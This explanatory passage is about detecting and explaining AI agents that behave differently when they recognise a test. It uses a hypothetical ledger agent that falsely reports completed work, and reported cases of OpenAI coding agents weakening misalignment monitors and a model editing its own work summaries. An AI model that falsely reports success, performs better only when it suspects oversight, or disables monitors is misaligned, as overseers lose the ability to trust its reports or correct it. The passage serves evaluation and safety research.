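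A difference in tasks can also make an ordinary limitation look like misconduct. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed transcripts for reward hacking and decided whether a model should be released. Many models seemed to misbehave, but they had often failed to read all the transcripts. The ledger agent could similarly stop partway through a long ledger and report success, believing it had finished. The firm can check for this by comparing failure rates on long and short ledgers, and by looking in the transcripts of failed runs for pages the agent never opened.

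An AI system may also suspect a test because of either the task or the environment. To separate the two, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses tasks from the institute's own work with Claude Code. A real task that looks like a test will look like one in real use too, so suspicion makes the test unrepresentative only when it comes from the test environment. The ledger firm should therefore begin by replaying copies of real orders in its tests, so that any difference in suspicion between tests and real use comes from the environment.

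### A model of recognised and unrecognised runs

The earlier formula for how recognition distorts a failure rate can be applied to the firm's figures. If a is the share of runs that the agent recognises as tests (or, in real use, mistakes for tests), f₁ its failure rate on those runs and f₀ its failure rate on the others, then

observed rate = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₀

Suppose the agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real jobs for tests, with f₁ = 0.05 per cent and f₀ = 0.55 per cent. The model then reproduces both of the firm's figures:

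tests: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10 per cent

real use: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 per cent

With these values, running more tests would bring the estimate ever closer to 0.1 per cent, which is five times too low.

The good fit is weak evidence that the system recognises the test, because the model has four unknowns and the firm has only two observed rates. All the rows below fit those rates equally well.

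| Tests recognised | Real jobs mistaken for tests | Failure rate when the agent suspects a test | Failure rate when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 82% | 10% | 0% | 0.56% |

The formula also fits if a has nothing to do with recognition. Suppose a is the share of runs in which the ledger connection holds, and the agent fails in 12 per cent of runs in which the connection drops and in no others. If the connection drops in 4 per cent of real jobs and 0.8 per cent of tests, the agent fails in 0.48 per cent of real jobs and 0.096 per cent of tests. The firm could not distinguish these rates from the ones it observed.

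The model does set a minimum for recognition. Write aₜ for the share of tests that the agent recognises and aᵣ for the share of real jobs that it mistakes for tests. Even an agent that never fails when it suspects a test still fails on the tests it does not recognise. If recognition is the only difference between tests and real use, then

test rate / real rate ≥ (1 − aₜ) / (1 − aᵣ)

The firm's ratio is one fifth. If aᵣ is 10 per cent, the agent must recognise at least 82 per cent of tests for recognition alone to explain the gap. This minimum is rough because it is based on only two test failures. If the true failure rate in tests were 0.36 per cent, the top of its confidence interval, recognising 35 per cent of tests would be enough.

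To apply the minimum, the firm has to measure *a*, but the available methods give very different results. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the model identified 45.5 per cent of tests when the institute asked it afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. So *a* for Opus 4.6 could be 2 per cent or 46 per cent, depending on the method. The gap was wider when Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench, a set of software-repair tasks. When asked, the model classified every transcript as a test. It reasoned about scoring or oversight in 29 per cent of them but never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

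Neither kind of measure gives *a* directly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking the model about it can prompt the recognition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares mentions in tests with mentions in real use, but this helps only if the model is equally inclined to mention its suspicions in both settings.

The ledger firm can check a measure of recognition by trying it on a model whose behaviour shows when it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to Python code in tests but not in real use. A type hint reveals that the model has recognised a test even if it never mentions this in its reasoning. If a method fails to detect recognition in that model, the firm has little reason to trust the method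 on its own agent.

A high recognition rate also weakens the evidence from clean tests. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of tests, only about 30 of the firm's original 300 runs went unrecognised. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs give an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate in unrecognised runs, not the 1 per cent that all 300 seem to give.

### Crossing test cues with visible recording

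To find out whether recognising a test lowers the failure rate, the firm has to change the cues and keep everything else the same. It should vary signs of recording separately from signs of a test. OpenAI found that during parts of their training, o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about how someone scores or oversees their work, in games as well as in tests. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming, whether it occurs in training, testing or real use. The ledger agent might therefore respond to signs of oversight even when it believes that a job is real.

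The firm takes copies of real orders and runs them on its test servers under four conditions. It assigns each run to a condition at random:

1. No test cues and no recording notice.
2. A notice that the firm records all actions, but no test cues.
3. Test cues, such as invented customer names and a line about a benchmark, but no recording notice.
4. Both the cues and the notice.

The same silent recording runs in all four conditions, so any delay it causes affects them equally. Runs without a notice contain a message of the same length about something neutral, such as office hours, in case the agent merely reacts to extra text. The comparison program works outside the agent's environment and evaluates every run the same way.

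The pattern of failures would point to different explanations.

| Explanation | No cues, no notice | Notice only | Cues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is more careful when it recognises a test | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The agent is more careful when it knows about the recording | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Either sign of inspection makes it more careful | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
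| Real orders are harder than invented ones | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The test servers or silent instruments prevent failures | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last row is ambiguous, because failures would also stay at 0.1 per cent throughout if the agent recognised the test from a clue the firm had forgotten to remove. The firm could resolve this by adding test cues to a random half of its live jobs, where the agent starts with little reason to suspect a test. It should do so only if the comparison program holds back false reports before they reach customers, since some agents become more careless when they think a job is a test.

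If the system recognised the test in every run with cues and in none without them, it would fail in 0.05 per cent of runs with cues and 0.55 per cent of runs without. By the usual power calculation, the firm would then need about 1,900 runs of each kind. Real cues are less effective. If they raise recognition only from 10 to 90 per cent, the failure rates are 0.1 per cent with cues and 0.5 per cent without, and the firm needs about 2,900 runs of each kind. Every run also counts towards the comparison between notice and no notice, so about 1,500 runs in each of the four conditions are enough for both comparisons. Testing whether the notice changes the effect of the cues would take far more runs, roughly 23,000 in total if that change were as large as the effect itself.

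Suppose the firm does 1,500 runs in each condition and gets these results:

| | No recording notice | Recording notice |
|---|---|---|
| No test cues | 8 false reports | 7 false reports |
| Test cues | 2 false reports | 1 false report |

The agent made 15 false reports in 3,000 runs without test cues and three in 3,000 with them. If the cues had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The two rates match those in real use and in the earlier tests, so the cues can account for the whole gap between real use and testing. The recording notice made no clear difference, with eight false reports when it was shown and ten when it was not, but these numbers are too small to rule out an effect, and the notice might cut the failure rate by two thirds or double it.

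The experiment shows that the cues lower the failure rate. The obvious explanation is that the agent recognises the test, but the benchmark line might instead remind it to be thorough. If so, a line that asks for thorough work without mentioning a test should lower the rate by the same amount.

Recognition may explain why the tests missed the failure, but it does not explain why the agent, without any test cues, reports success falsely in about one job in 200 and reports honestly in the rest. The firm now has a test that reproduces this rate, but it still has to find out what causes the false reports.

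### Using saved points to save runs

The firm has complete records of 100 failed jobs, so it can restart them from saved points. Suppose that many of the failures follow a timeout during a write, and that the agent fails in 12 per cent of restarts from just after the timeout. If test cues reduce this rate by the same factor of five, it will fall to 2.4 per cent. Detecting that difference takes about 110 restarts with cues and 110 without, compared with 2,900 full runs in each condition.

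The firm should spread these restarts over many of the failed jobs, because repeats of one job add little information about the others. It can also restart from each saved point with and without the cues, so that differences between jobs cancel out.

Restarts can detect only what the cues change after the saved point. Suppose an agent that recognises a test writes its entries in smaller batches, and smaller batches rarely time out. The cues would then prevent most failures before the run reached the saved point, and the restarts could show no effect. The firm also has to add the cues to a transcript that the agent began without them, which may look odd to the agent. The crossed experiment has neither problem, so the firm should trust it over the restarts if the two disagree about the overall effect of the cues.

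The restarts are better for finding the cause of the failure, because the firm can change the error message, the instructions or the agent's reasoning before each one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. If the ledger agent's reasoning includes "this is probably a test", the firm can delete that sentence before restarting and see whether the agent fails more often.

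### Two published methods of investigation

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated method for explaining unexpected behaviour. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out responses that look odd. An agent then makes 5 to 15 separate changes to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. A separate judge assesses whether the results support the agent's explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

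In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the code did not use those inputs as a maximum and a minimum.

For its evaluation data, CHIVE counts an edit as changing a behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift unpredictably with trivial rewording. The wide margins are necessary because each set has only 30 responses. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference in rates between two sets of that size has a standard error of about 13 points.

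CHIVE cannot work on the ledger failure from the start of a run, because 30 runs at a 0.5 per cent failure rate have only a 14 per cent chance of including a failure. It would work better from a saved point where most restarts fail. If the agent fails in 21 of 30 restarts from a point after it has stated that an incomplete write succeeded, it would be easy to see the effect of an edit that cuts this to two or three.

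In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the systems that monitor its AI for misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may not understand why monitoring is important, or they may have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". To decide between these explanations, OpenAI plans to build paired tests, repeatedly sample how agents continue from the same point, and probe the models' internal activations.

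| | CHIVE | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Odd responses found among many prompts | Incidents during internal work |
| Explanations under test | Proposed by a language model during the investigation | Two, stated before the experiments |
| Main evidence | Failure rates before and after changes to the prompt | Paired tests and restarts from the same point |
| Use of internal activations | Gave no help in predicting behaviour | Planned |

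If the explanations predict different results, stating them beforehand makes it harder to fit a story to whatever the experiments show. Investigators could test the predictions with pairs of tasks. One task would be easier to finish without a monitor, and the other without an equally inconvenient component, such as a tool that tidies code. Agents that remove whatever gets in their way should remove both about equally often, while agents with a particular tendency to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often.

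Another pair could test whether the model understands what monitoring is for by explaining this in only one version. A model that had not understood the purpose should then leave the monitor alone. But the explanation might also lead the model to suspect a test of its attitude to monitoring. Explaining the code-tidying tool at equal length in the other version would not fully solve this, because only the explanation of monitoring hints at oversight. OpenAI would need to measure separately how much such a hint changes behaviour.

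The agents weakened the monitoring during real work, whereas the paired tests will presumably be artificial. If the agents left every monitor in place in those tests, OpenAI would be in the same position as the ledger firm after its 300 clean tests. A high rate of weakened monitoring would also be hard to interpret, because in OpenAI's own comparison, models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings less in tests than in real use. Resampling from the recorded incidents avoids some of these difficulties because the tasks are real, though an agent may still notice that tool results are simulated.

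Reading internal activations is the least certain part of the plan. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for interpreting activations than with the transcript alone, and the same was true of two other models given the task. Two of the tools were models that describe activations in words (activation oracles and one other kind), and the third was a method that breaks activations down into labelled features.

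The tools usually identified both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The second tool's output contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour. A linear probe might still work for one well-defined distinction, such as whether the model represents a component as a monitor. The experiment also excluded steering, which could show whether that representation affects what the agent does. A probe reading alone would be a clue to follow up with restarts.

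### Acting without a known cause

The ledger firm's experiment might have produced a less useful result. If every condition had given four or five false reports, for example, the overall rate would have been about 0.3 per cent, between the test rate and the real rate, with no sign that the cues or the notice mattered. The firm would still have had 25 false reports a night to deal with.

Some safeguards work whatever the cause. The firm already has a program that compares ledgers with orders, so it can run the comparison before the agent's message goes out and hold the message back if the totals differ. If the program also stops one good job in 500, staff will have about 35 jobs to review each night: 25 with false reports and ten good ones. They should save the full record of each stopped job before running it again, because the second attempt will almost always succeed, and without the record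 the firm would lose its evidence of what went wrong.

OpenAI took a similar approach while the behaviour of its coding agents remained unexplained. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI updated an automatic reviewer, which it already required for all internal use of Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the monitoring is adequate) for each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that does not meet this requirement.

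How long such a block works depends on the cause of the behaviour, which is unknown. An agent that misunderstood the purpose of monitoring has no reason to look for a way around the block, but an agent with a tendency to evade monitoring might. OpenAI should therefore count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because if the reviewer stops every attempt, the number of disabled monitors will fall to zero even if agents still tend to evade monitoring.

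The cause matters more when a developer wants to give an agent new responsibilities. If the ledger agent fails only when a connection drops during a write, the firm can reasonably let it draft emails. If the agent is less careful whenever it sees no sign of a test, the firm's clean results for every other task are also in doubt. Suppose the firm wants the agent to pay invoices and has run 3,000 clean tests of this task. Until the firm can rule out recognition as the cause, it should count only the tests that the agent did not recognise. If the agent recognised 90 per cent of the 3,000, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. That might be acceptable for small payments that a person can recover, but not for large irreversible ones.

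The firm also needs a rule for reopening the investigation. With 5,000 jobs a night and a steady 0.5 per cent failure rate, there will usually be between 15 and 35 false reports a night. An alarm set at 45 would go off by chance about once in 14 years if failures were independent. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of going off on the first night. A sudden rise might be the best opportunity to find the cause, because the firm could compare its date with the dates of changes to the model, servers and customers' software.

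Telling others about an unexplained failure can also help, since another firm may have seen it under different conditions. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour more quickly, even if it has not fully solved the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for its publication. OpenAI warned that its reports on six individual cases did not indicate how often misalignment occurs. In one case, it found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work. That failure could be common or extremely rare, depending on how many runs OpenAI searched. If the ledger firm publishes its own case, it should give the number of jobs as well as the number of false reports, and list the explanations it has already tested.
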